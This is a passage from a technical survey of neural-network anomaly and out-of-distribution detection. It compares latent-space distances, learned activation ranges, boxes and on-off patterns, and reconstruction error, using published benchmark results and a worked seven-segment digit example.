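They also trained the network on all MNIST digits except twos, and it still copied twos well. They concluded that the latent vectors can reveal an anomaly even when the copy does not. They found that the network did better than three earlier methods for every digit, but did not score the same network by its reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much the second encoder contributed.

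### Distance in a classifier's features

Latent distance can also be measured in a classifier, usually with the activations just before its final layer, often called its features. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues computed the mean feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean.

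They justified this by noting that if the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the probability of each class would have exactly the form that a classifier's final layer computes. They inferred that the features of a trained classifier might follow such distributions. The inference is weak, because other distributions lead to the same form.

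One test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The AUROC was 0.899 with the classifier's top probability and 0.939 with the Mahalanobis distance. ODIN, an existing method that also uses the output probabilities, reached 0.967.

Lee and colleagues outperformed it with two additions. They slightly changed each image to bring it closer to the nearest class mean, which separated normal images from anomalies more clearly. They also combined the distances from several layers. Together, the two changes raised the AUROC to 0.991.

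The second addition requires a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues learned these weights from validation examples, but *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) warns that weights learned from one kind of anomaly may not work for others.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the Mahalanobis distance works for a different reason than its inventors thought. They applied PCA to the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using only the nine directions with the greatest variance, they classified 94.1% of the images correctly, the same as with all 512. Using the other 503, they classified only 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

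However, those 503 directions alone reached an AUROC of 0.939 for detecting house numbers, the same as all 512 together. A single mean for all the images worked as well as ten class means. The useful information was mostly in directions that hardly vary on normal images and matter little for classification. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to deviations in these directions because it divides by their small variances.

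The Mahalanobis distance is less reliable across different anomalies than the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. Sun and colleagues compared the two in the features of one CIFAR-10 classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. The Mahalanobis distance missed 6% of the anomalies in one collection but 84% in a collection of photographs of places. On average over five collections, it missed 38%, while the distance to the *k*-th neighbour missed 29%.

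In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many of these failures to the length of the feature vectors. They studied classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In many of these networks, inputs with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether they were normal or not. Single-colour images often produce small activations, so a detector can miss them even though they look nothing like the training photographs.

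To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction counts. This reduced the share of missed anomalies from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 networks and five collections of anomalies, again with 95% of normal images let through. The distance to the *k*-th neighbour missed 48.9%, so its advantage on CIFAR-10 did not extend to these networks.

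They also tried 17 kinds of simple artificial images on three of the networks. The original method failed on 5 kinds with one network, 10 with another and 14 with the third, while the new method failed on none.

Normalising made the result worse for three of the 44 networks. In two of those three, the lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian assumption predicts. Normalising also discards any evidence in the length. In the example of the line, it would make (10, 10) indistinguishable from the normal point (1, 1).

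The method is still in use. *ReMaD* measures the distance to the nearest class mean. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised version and also measures how much an input's distances to the class means vary. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies the original distance to recordings of brain activity. The distance detected shuffled channels, resampled signals and a changed reference electrode better than scores based on the classifier's predictions.

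### Whether normal activations form one compact cloud

Measured features do not closely match the picture suggested by distances to a mean, in which normal inputs fill a dense ball and anomalies lie outside it. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class statistically and found that they did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein found many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and found that some classes spread more widely than others.

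Normal data can also form several clusters. Moghaddam and Pentland expected this when the training images show an object from several angles or in different lighting. For photographs of hands, they replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of ten. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group the activations into clusters and record separate ranges for each, because a single set of ranges rarely fits real data well.

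Even if the latent vectors of normal data follow a perfect Gaussian distribution, practically none of them lie near the mean when the latent space has many dimensions. Suppose each vector has 256 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the mean is a sum of 256 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √256 = 16. The standard deviation of that distance is about 0.7, so the vectors form a thin shell around the mean.

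An anomaly that the encoder maps to the centre would get a Mahalanobis distance of 0, lower than that of any normal input. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem. Two normal vectors are typically √512 ≈ 22.6 apart, while the centre is only about 16 from each, so the centre can get a lower anomaly score than a real normal input.

Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) reported such gaps in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*. They trained an autoencoder on photographs of galaxies, and any two normal galaxies were at least about 5 apart in its latent space.

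### Compressing the normal data on a hypersphere

Ascarate and colleagues changed the variational autoencoder to bring normal inputs closer together in latent space. The usual penalty pulls the latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian, which in many dimensions spreads them almost evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly all of that surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. With 256 dimensions, the angle between a random vector and the pole is typically within about 4 degrees of a right angle.

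Their network describes each latent vector by its length *r* and *n* − 1 angles, where *n* is now the number of latent dimensions. The first coordinate is *r* cos *φ*₁, the second is *r* sin *φ*₁ cos *φ*₂, and so on. A new penalty pulls the cosines of all the angles towards 1 and the length towards √*n*. This moves the normal data from the equator into a small region near the pole.

Shrinking the angles quickly reduces the available space. With 20 dimensions and small angles, making every angle 1% smaller shrinks the space by about 85%, while making the radius 1% smaller shrinks it by 17%. The anomaly score is the average distance to the three nearest training vectors.

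They tested the method on two datasets with real anomalies. One contains Mars rover images, where the anomalies include meteorites and drill holes. The other's anomalies are galaxies that at least 90% of volunteers had called odd. The table gives the AUROC and the share of anomalies missed by a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

| Method | Mars: AUROC | Mars: missed | Galaxies: AUROC | Galaxies: missed |
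|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 0.669 | 63% | 0.740 | 80% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.617 | 90% | 0.709 | 81% |
| Autoencoder, latent neighbours | 0.681 | 64% | 0.754 | 72% |
| Variational autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.653 | 88% | 0.730 | 80% |
| Variational autoencoder, latent neighbours | 0.664 | 66% | 0.741 | 77% |
| Compressed, one angle | 0.712 | 63% | 0.773 | 82% |
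| Compressed, all angles | 0.764 | 62% | 0.789 | 80% |

In each ordinary network, latent distance did better than reconstruction error on both datasets. Compressing all the angles gave the highest AUROC but hardly helped at this threshold. It missed almost as many anomalies as comparing raw pixels did on the Mars dataset, and more than the plain autoencoder did on the galaxy dataset. The extra calculations also made training 32% slower with 200 latent dimensions.

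In another test, Ascarate and colleagues used the class labels of CIFAR-10 to give each class its own compact region. The anomalies were similar photographs from CIFAR-100. Their method missed 23% of them, compared with 50% for the best of the other methods, while the AUROCs were nearly equal at 0.895 and 0.898. The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers. When Ascarate and colleagues rebuilt the nearest-neighbour method, its AUROC was only 0.615 instead of the published 0.879, so differences in the networks or their training may account for part of the gap.

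Clustering the normal data more tightly in latent space does not always improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection got worse with CenterLoss, a training method that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre.

Latent distance also fails when anomalies lie among the normal data. Ascarate and colleagues treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, without using the labels of the nine. The average AUROC was about 0.5 at best, and for several classes it was below 0.5, meaning that those unseen classes looked more normal than the normal images. This happened with raw pixels and with the latent spaces of ordinary and variational autoencoders. They suspect the photographs' varied backgrounds are the cause, and they advise against class-split tests when the normal data have no class labels.

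## Learned limits on what activations may do

Latent distance summarizes a whole activation vector in one number. A detector can instead check whether the activations meet conditions that held on the normal data, called activation constraints. Researchers find these constraints by running normal inputs through the network and recording what always, or nearly always, holds. For example, a unit's activation may stay between 0 and 2 on every digit.

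Reconstruction error also measures how badly an input violates an activation constraint. In an autoencoder, the constraint is that each output nearly equals the matching input pixel, which holds on normal data. Autoencoders are trained specifically to satisfy this constraint, while most of the constraints below are by-products of training for another task.

### From single ranges to relations

Suppose two units have the activations (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0, 0.9) on four normal inputs. One can extract several kinds of constraint from them, here ordered from simple to rich:

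- A range per unit. The first unit stays between 0 and 0.8, and the second between 0 and 0.9. The score is the number of units outside their ranges, or how far outside they are.
- A box around a group of units. All the ranges in a box must hold at once. Grouping similar inputs first gives two small boxes, one with the first unit between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second at 0, the other with the first at 0 and the second between 0.7 and 0.9. The score counts or measures the violations of the box that fits best.
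- An on-off pattern. This records only whether each activation is positive. The normal patterns are (on, off) and (off, on). The score is the smallest number of units that would have to switch to produce a recorded pattern.
- A relation between units. The product of the two activations is 0 on all four inputs. The score is how far the product is from its normal range.

Each kind misses something:

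| New activations | Single ranges | Two boxes | On-off pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8) | passes | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| (3, 0) | flagged | flagged | passes | passes |
| (0.3, 0) | passes | flagged | passes | passes |

The two boxes flag all three inputs, but they would also flag a new normal input with activations (0.85, 0). Tighter constraints find more anomalies and need more normal data to avoid false alarms.

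### Counting units outside their range

RangeAD, by Hinkamp and colleagues, uses only single ranges, and its anomaly score is the number of units whose values fall outside them. The idea came from "dead" units, which output 0 for every input after training because their weighted sums are never positive. More generally, the weights and the training data limit the values any unit takes.

Each range leaves out a share *σ* of the unit's normal values at each end, so each unit falls outside its range on a share 2*σ* of normal inputs. With *N* units, the expected score of a normal input is therefore 2*σN* rather than 0. In one of the tests, *N* was 4,416 and *σ* was 0.01, which gives about 88. A score of 88 is ordinary in that network, but it would be high with *σ* = 0.001, where the expected score is about 9.

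The average score is 2*σN* whether or not the units vary together, but the spread depends on how correlated they are. If all 4,416 units were independent, at *σ* = 0.01 the standard deviation would be about 9, and a score of 120 would be very unusual. If they all left their ranges on the same inputs, 98% of normal inputs would score 0 and the other 2% would score 4,416. Real networks lie in between, so a user has to measure the spread on held-out normal data. The threshold of 10% of units that Hinkamp and colleagues suggest is five times the expected score at *σ* = 0.01 but fifty times at *σ* = 0.001.

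The first test of RangeAD used 12 datasets of tabular records. For each dataset, a small classifier was trained on the normal classes, and RangeAD recorded the ranges of activations in two of its layers, before the ReLU. RangeAD's mean AUROC was 0.79 with the weakest of three network sizes, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder, the best of 18 other methods. Excluding the classifier's own calculations, which are needed anyway, RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the autoencoder's time.

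The choice of datasets may have favoured RangeAD, because Hinkamp and colleagues kept only those on which the classifier was at least 70% accurate. But the classifier's training explains only part of the result. With random weights, the same networks already had a higher mean AUROC than almost all the other methods, and training improved it further.

When Hinkamp and colleagues instead set the limits beyond the smallest and largest values on normal data, there were fewer false alarms, but the AUROC was at most 0.76, compared with almost 0.8 for quantiles. A likely reason is that such wide ranges give most inputs, including many mild anomalies, a score of 0, so the score can't rank these inputs.

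For images, they used a classifier trained on ImageNet and recorded the ranges on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They monitored either 4,416 units or 17,664 units elsewhere in the network, with *σ* at 0.01 or 0.001. The normal test images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Another test used city sounds, with gunshots as the anomalies. The table gives the AUROC, with the span across the versions of RangeAD. Isolation forest is an older method that splits the data at random and gives a high score to inputs that become isolated after only a few splits.

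| Anomalies | RangeAD | Autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical images | 0.91–0.96 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Optical illusions with animals | 0.989–0.995 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Gunshots | 0.88–0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Unlike the autoencoder, RangeAD did not rank the astronomical images in reverse. The comparison is not quite fair, because limited memory meant the autoencoder could train on only a tenth of the photographs. Isolation forest did slightly better than every version of RangeAD on the illusions.

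### Boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling used boxes around activations before RangeAD, in *Outside the Box* (2019). They borrowed the idea from program analysis, where boxes describe the values that variables can take. Their monitor checks layers near a classifier's output. For each class, it collects the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images, groups them into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, the monitor accepts the answer only if the activations lie in one of that class's boxes.

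In their small example, one class has the box [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] and a second has [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. If the network assigns an input with activations (0.02, 0.3) to the first class, the monitor rejects the answer, even though these activations fall inside the second class's box.

The monitor never rejects an image that was used to build it. A new normal image can still fall just outside a box, and enlarging the boxes prevents this. In a test with five MNIST digits as normal and the other five as anomalies, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. But an input inside a box is not necessarily normal, because a box also contains the empty space between the training vectors.

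Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, by Yahiaoui and colleagues, replaces the verdict of "inside" or "outside" with a score that can rank inputs. One version counts the values outside their ranges, and another adds up how far outside they are. For the first box above, the vector (0.6, 0.4) is outside both ranges, by 0.08 and 0.05, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.13. The vector (2, 0.48) has a count of only 1 but a distance of 1.48, so the two versions can rank the same inputs differently. If a class has several boxes, the method uses the lowest score.

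The method can also combine the scores for all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.6 of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog, and the image's counts for those classes are 10 and 40, the combined score is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 40 = 22.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a channel applies the same weights at every position of the image. If each position had its own range, merely moving an object would affect the score, so Yahiaoui and colleagues summarise each channel by its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is active. They tested the method on anomalies far from the normal photographs, such as textures, and on anomalies close to them, such as photographs of similar objects. The table gives the AUROC, with the combined count for the boxes.

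| Normal data, anomalies | Mahalanobis distance | *k*-th neighbour | Boxes | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.694 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 0.814 |

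Boxes gave the best results on far anomalies for both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, the best method was SCALE, which adjusts the activations before computing a score from the classifier's output. In two transformers, boxes did best on near anomalies.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, constraining the last three convolutional layers as well as the features before the output raised the AUROC for far anomalies from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered it for near ones from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which similar photographs share, so constraining their ranges may add false alarms without helping to detect the new object.

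### On-off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded only whether each unit was on or off. For each class, they stored every pattern that occurred on correctly classified training images, and they also accepted any pattern that differed from a stored one in at most *γ* units. With 40 units and *γ* = 2, each stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns.

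They used the monitor to find digits that an MNIST classifier might misread. The classifier misread 1.19% of the validation images, from which one can also work out how many of the errors the monitor found:

| *γ* | Images flagged | Flagged images misread | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A higher tolerance makes each warning more likely to indicate an error, but most errors then go unflagged. Even at *γ* = 2, the network had read about two thirds of the flagged digits correctly.

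Patterns don't record the size of an activation, so 3 counts the same as 0.1. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) proposes using several bits per unit to record which interval its value lies in. But *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the number of differing bits then no longer has a clear meaning. If four consecutive intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

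Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, instead looked for one pattern per digit. It includes only the units that are on, or off, for at least a share *δ* of that digit's training images. Lowering *δ* makes the pattern stricter, because more units qualify. The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros and 9,020 other digits:

| *δ* | Zeros that fit the pattern for zero | Other digits that fit it |
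|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |

At *δ* = 0.99, each unit in the pattern disagrees with at most 1% of the training zeros, but together the units exclude 21% of the test zeros. Exceptions add up in the same way in RangeAD, where normal inputs score about 88. If each constraint has a few exceptions, a detector that requires every constraint to hold will raise many false alarms, while one that counts violations can allow for them.

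Geng and colleagues looked for activation patterns that could be used in proofs about the network. For some patterns, a computer can verify that the network outputs the same digit for every input that fits the pattern. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images. The proof concerns only the network's output, so a letter that fits the pattern for zero is guaranteed to be classified as a zero.

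### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

A common objection is that separate ranges miss anomalies like (0.7, 0.8) in the first table, where each value is ordinary but the combination is new.

Hinkamp and colleagues reply that a range on a unit already restricts combinations of the unit's inputs. Suppose the normal inputs lie on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁ between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each value in the input (0.9, −0.9) is normal on its own. But a unit that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0 on all normal inputs and 1.8 on this one, which is outside the unit's normal range.

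The weights do not have to be this well chosen. Before adding the bias and applying the ReLU, a unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ computes a value between −|*w*₁ + *w*₂| and |*w*₁ + *w*₂| on the normal inputs. On the anomaly, this value has size 0.9 · |*w*₁ − *w*₂|. If the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, the anomaly's value falls outside the normal range in about 47% of units. This may be why RangeAD worked well even with untrained networks.

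The reply is weaker when a unit has many inputs. If a unit sums hundreds of pixels, their ordinary variation gives it a wide range, and one odd pair of pixels hardly changes the sum. The objection also applies to the units themselves, since two of them can have ordinary values in a new combination. A later layer may combine those two units, but not necessarily in a way that reveals the anomaly.

Clustering is another remedy, because several small boxes exclude much of the space between groups of normal inputs. Henzinger and colleagues tried restricting pairs of units directly with "octagons", boxes with extra limits on the sum and difference of each pair. In the first example, the two activations add up to between 0.6 and 0.9 on normal inputs, so an octagon would exclude (0.7, 0.8), whose sum is 1.5.

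On MNIST, however, boxes in four layers found more anomalies than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This favours adding layers over adding pairs when computing time is short. Limits on pairs may still be useful, because the octagons were tested on only one layer. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes because richer shapes take more computation.

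The best evidence that relations help comes from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019). For every pair of channels in a layer, the method multiplies the two activations at each position and adds up the products. The sum depends on whether the two channels' features occur in the same place. If both channels have the activations (1, 0) at two positions, the sum is 1. If the second channel has (0, 1) instead, the sum is 0, even though it contains the same values.

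They stored the minimum and maximum of each sum for each class, and scored each violation as a fraction of the limit it broke. If the maximum is 2 and a new image reaches 3, the score is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. They also repeated the calculation with the activations raised to powers of up to 10, which emphasises the strongest ones.

With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, this method detected the most anomalies in 15 of 24 tests with different networks and datasets, tied for the best result in 6 and came second in 3. The competing methods included the Mahalanobis distance, which had an advantage because Sastry and Oore tuned it on examples of the anomalies. Their method did poorly when the anomalies were photographs similar to the normal ones, such as CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

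They also tried only the sums of each channel with itself, which contain no information about pairs of different channels. Using all the sums was generally more reliable, though not in every test. Relations between channels seem to help detection, but much of it may still come from the individual channels.

### Constraints from further training

The limits described so far come from simple records of normal activations. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) instead learn ranges as part of an autoencoder. Each unit in its bottleneck represents a box of input values, such as a range of payment amounts together with a range of times. The unit's activation shows how well the input fits that box compared with the other boxes. The decoder reconstructs the input from these activations, and the anomaly score is the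 reconstruction error, measured by absolute differences.

The boxes have soft edges so that training can move them. With the setting Diop and Plantevit use, a value 0.2 outside its range multiplies the box's weight by at most 0.12, and two such values multiply it by at most 0.014. Other boxes then determine more of the copy. If the input lies far outside all the boxes, the bottleneck activations approach fixed values and the copy is near the centre of the normal data, so the error is large.

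On 48 tabular datasets, the method had the best average rank by AUROC among 23 methods, but its lead over six of them was not statistically significant. It also trained on clean data, while most of the others trained on contaminated data. Diop and Plantevit prove a minimum error for inputs far outside the boxes, but the proof requires a restricted decoder that they did not use for this ranking.

In *A³*, Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020) trained a second network to find the constraints. This "alarm network" takes the activations of an existing autoencoder or classifier as input and outputs the probability that the original input is an anomaly. It learns from normal data, random noise that serves as artificial anomalies, and a few real anomalies. It can use any combination of activations, but its rule is much harder to interpret than a list of ranges.

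In one test, the digits 4 to 9 were normal and zeros and ones were the anomalies. The autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.40, while the alarm network reached 1.00 using the same autoencoder's activations. However, the alarm network was trained with 100 labelled zeros and ones, and an existing method that also used labelled anomalies reached 0.99. When the test also included twos and threes, which were not among the labelled anomalies, the alarm network's AUROC was 0.92.

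Sperl and colleagues then removed the labelled anomalies and used a variational autoencoder to generate artificial ones. With the digits 0 to 5 as normal and sixes and sevens as anomalies, the AUROC was still 0.98. With 4 to 9 as normal and zeros and ones as anomalies, it fell to 0.67. The first test had shown that the activations contained enough information to separate these digits, but without labelled anomalies the alarm network did not reliably learn to use it.

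## The test with handwritten zeros and fives

A common explanation of reconstruction error uses an autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros and then given a five. The autoencoder has only been trained to reproduce round outlines, so it should reconstruct the five poorly, and the large error should mark the five as an anomaly. How well this works depends on the choice of digits and the width of the bottleneck.

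### Seven segments instead of 784 pixels

All the scores can be worked out by hand for digits on a seven-segment display, like that of a pocket calculator. Six outer segments form a rectangle, and a seventh crosses the middle. A zero lights the six outer segments. A five lights all the segments except the upper right and lower left.

Suppose the normal data are zeros whose six outer segments are equally bright, with every brightness from 0.6 to 1 equally common. Each normal image is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), where the last number is the middle segment. These images lie on a line through the origin, so a linear autoencoder with a single bottleneck unit can reproduce them perfectly. The encoder adds up the outer segments and divides by √6. The decoder divides by √6 again, assigns the result to every outer segment, and sets the middle segment to 0.

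The outer segments of a five at full brightness add up to 4. Its latent value is 4/√6 ≈ 1.63, and its copy has 2/3 in each outer segment and 0 in the middle. The squared differences are:

- (1/3)² for each of the four lit outer segments, or 4/9 together
- (2/3)² for each of the two dark ones, or 8/9 together
- 1 for the middle segment

They add up to 7/3, while a normal zero has an error of 0. Reconstruction error therefore detects this five, as expected.

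Latent distance does not distinguish the five from the zeros. The latent values of the zeros run from 1.47 to 2.45 with a mean of 1.96. The five falls inside this range, and a third of the zeros are further from the mean than it is. The encoder measures only the total brightness of the outer segments, which is the same for the five as for a zero with brightness 2/3.

One can also record the range of values each segment takes across the zeros, which is 0.6 to 1 for the outer segments and always 0 for the middle one. The five falls outside three of these seven ranges. The table also includes a noisy zero, whose outer segments alternate between 0.95 and 0.65, and two more anomalies.

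| Input | Reconstruction error | Latent value (zeros: 1.47 to 2.45) | Segments out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, brightness 0.8 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Noisy zero | 0.135 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Five, brightness 1 | 2.33 | 1.63 | 3 |
| Five, brightness 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Zero, brightness 3 | 0 | 7.35 | 6 |

Dimming the five to a fifth of its brightness divides its error by 25, which makes it smaller than the noisy zero's error. A threshold low enough to catch the dim five would therefore also flag the noisy zero. The zero with brightness 3 is on the line, so the network copies it perfectly, but its latent value is 19 standard deviations from the mean. The segment ranges catch all three anomalies, but they would accept a zero whose outer segments alternate between 1 and 0.6, which has an error of 0.24.

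### One autoencoder per digit

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden and colleagues ran this kind of test on MNIST in 2018. For each digit, they trained ten autoencoders with bottlenecks of 2 to 798 units on images of that digit alone. They scored the test images by reconstruction error alone and by reconstruction error combined with latent distance. The table gives the AUROC for zeros and fives.

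| Bottleneck units | Zeros normal: error | Zeros normal: combined | Fives normal: error | Fives normal: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.904 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.994 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.790 | 0.942 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.885 |
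| 256 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

In each case, all nine other digits are the anomalies, so no figure measures zeros against fives alone. But the overall AUROC can set a lower limit for that pair, because it is the average of the AUROCs for the nine other digits, weighted by how common each is. Fives make up about a tenth of the images that are not zeros. With 8 units, the overall AUROC is 0.989, so the AUROC for zeros against fives must be at least about 0.88, even if every wrongly ordered pair contained a five. The textbook case therefore works well at this width. For the reverse test at the same width, the overall AUROC of 0.855 is too low to give any limit for the single pair.

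Reconstruction error can separate some pairs of digits much better than others. *Anomaly Detection Based on Multiple-Hypothesis Autoencoder* (2021) describes an experiment, repeated 30 times, in which an autoencoder was trained only on ones. Of the other digits, sevens had reconstruction errors most like those of the ones.

Reconstruction error works best with a narrow bottleneck, 8 units for zeros and 2 for fives. Wider bottlenecks mostly make it worse, because the network also gets better at copying the other digits. For zeros, however, the AUROC rises from 0.854 with 128 units to 0.954 with 256. Denouden and colleagues report one network per digit and width, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

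A bottleneck can also be too narrow for the normal data. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) shows that when autoencoders are trained on all ten digits, almost every copy is recognisable as the right digit with 16 units, but some look like the wrong digit with 8. A single digit needs fewer units than all ten. Without examples of anomalies, it is possible to measure how well normal digits are copied at each width, but not which width makes anomalies stand out most.

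With 16 units, the zero network copied some other digits better than at least 48% of the real zeros in the test set. Denouden and colleagues picked these examples to show the problem, and such cases must be uncommon because the AUROC was 0.979. But any threshold on the error that catches them would also flag about half of the zeros.

The paper also gives false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%, but doesn't state which class counts as positive. Its precision figures make sense only if the other digits are the positives. On this reading, the false-positive rate is the share of zeros or fives that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the other digits. Reconstruction error with 8 units then flags 4% of the zeros but 98% of the fives.

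The second figure looks too high for a score with an AUROC of 0.855. A likely cause is the handwritten ones. They make up about 12% of the digits that are not fives, so a threshold that misses only 5% of those digits has to flag more than half of the ones. If the network reconstructs most ones more accurately than fives, that threshold also flags nearly every five.

### Adding the latent distance

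The combined score adds the Mahalanobis distance *D* of the latent vector from the mean of the normal data to the reconstruction error *e*:

*D*/*s*₁ + *e*/*s*₂,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of *D* and *e* on held-out normal images. Without this division, the score with the larger numbers would dominate the sum.

On the seven-segment display, *D* for the normal zeros is spread evenly from 0 to 1.73, which gives *s*₁ = 0.5. Suppose slight noise in the held-out zeros makes *s*₂ = 0.05.

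| Input | *D*/*s*₁ | *e*/*s*₂ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, brightness 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Noisy zero | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Five, brightness 1 | 2.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Five, brightness 0.2 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| Zero, brightness 3 | 38.1 | 0 | 38.1 |

A threshold of 5 now separates all three anomalies from the zeros, which neither score could do alone.

On real digits, the combined score helped most at medium widths. With 64 units, it raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.994 for zeros and from 0.790 to 0.942 for fives. It also made the choice of width less critical, since its AUROC for zeros stayed above 0.97 from 2 to 128 units. The 32-unit network for fives wrongly flagged 99.8% of real fives with reconstruction error and 20.2% with the combined score.

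With 2 units, however, combining the scores lowered the AUROC for fives from 0.920 to 0.802. Two latent values leave little room to separate the digits, so many other digits may land among the fives, as the five on the display lands among the zeros. The distance would then add noise to a score that already worked well. The weights cannot prevent this, because *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much each score varies on normal images, not how well it detects anomalies.

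The combined score also performed worse than reconstruction error for zeros when the bottleneck had 512 or 798 units. The layers before the bottleneck had already reduced each image to 98 numbers, so many of the latent values in a wider bottleneck depend on each other. There are then many directions in which normal activations hardly vary, which may have made the Mahalanobis distance numerically unstable.

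Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) also found in *DDR-ID* that adding two scores is not always better than using one. Their method splits an image into a normal part and a remainder, with a separate autoencoder for each. One score is the distance between the normal part's latent vector and a fixed centre. The other compares the copy of the normal part with the image the decoder produces from that centre, so it differs from the usual reconstruction error. The table gives the average AUROC with one class as normal.

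| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.956 | 0.637 |
| Image difference | 0.957 | 0.624 |
| Sum of both | 0.958 | 0.605 |
| One of the two, chosen for each class | 0.962 | 0.654 |

For each class, they chose the score with the lower average on held-out normal images. This method requires no anomalous images, and on both datasets it did better than summing the two scores.

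Researchers still combine the two ideas. *MaRS* (2026) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the features of a large pretrained network and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the part it fails to reconstruct. Latent distance alone can also do much better than reconstruction error. In a test on robot inspection, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance detected every out-of-distribution case, while reconstruction error was among the worst scores. However, the distance tended to overfit the calibration data.

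### Why fives are harder than zeros

At every width in the table from Denouden and colleagues, reconstruction error had a lower AUROC with fives as the normal digit than with zeros. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, found the same gap with several methods, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Zeros normal | Fives normal |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 0.971 | 0.738 |
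| Isolation forest | 0.980 | 0.855 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.976 | 0.782 |
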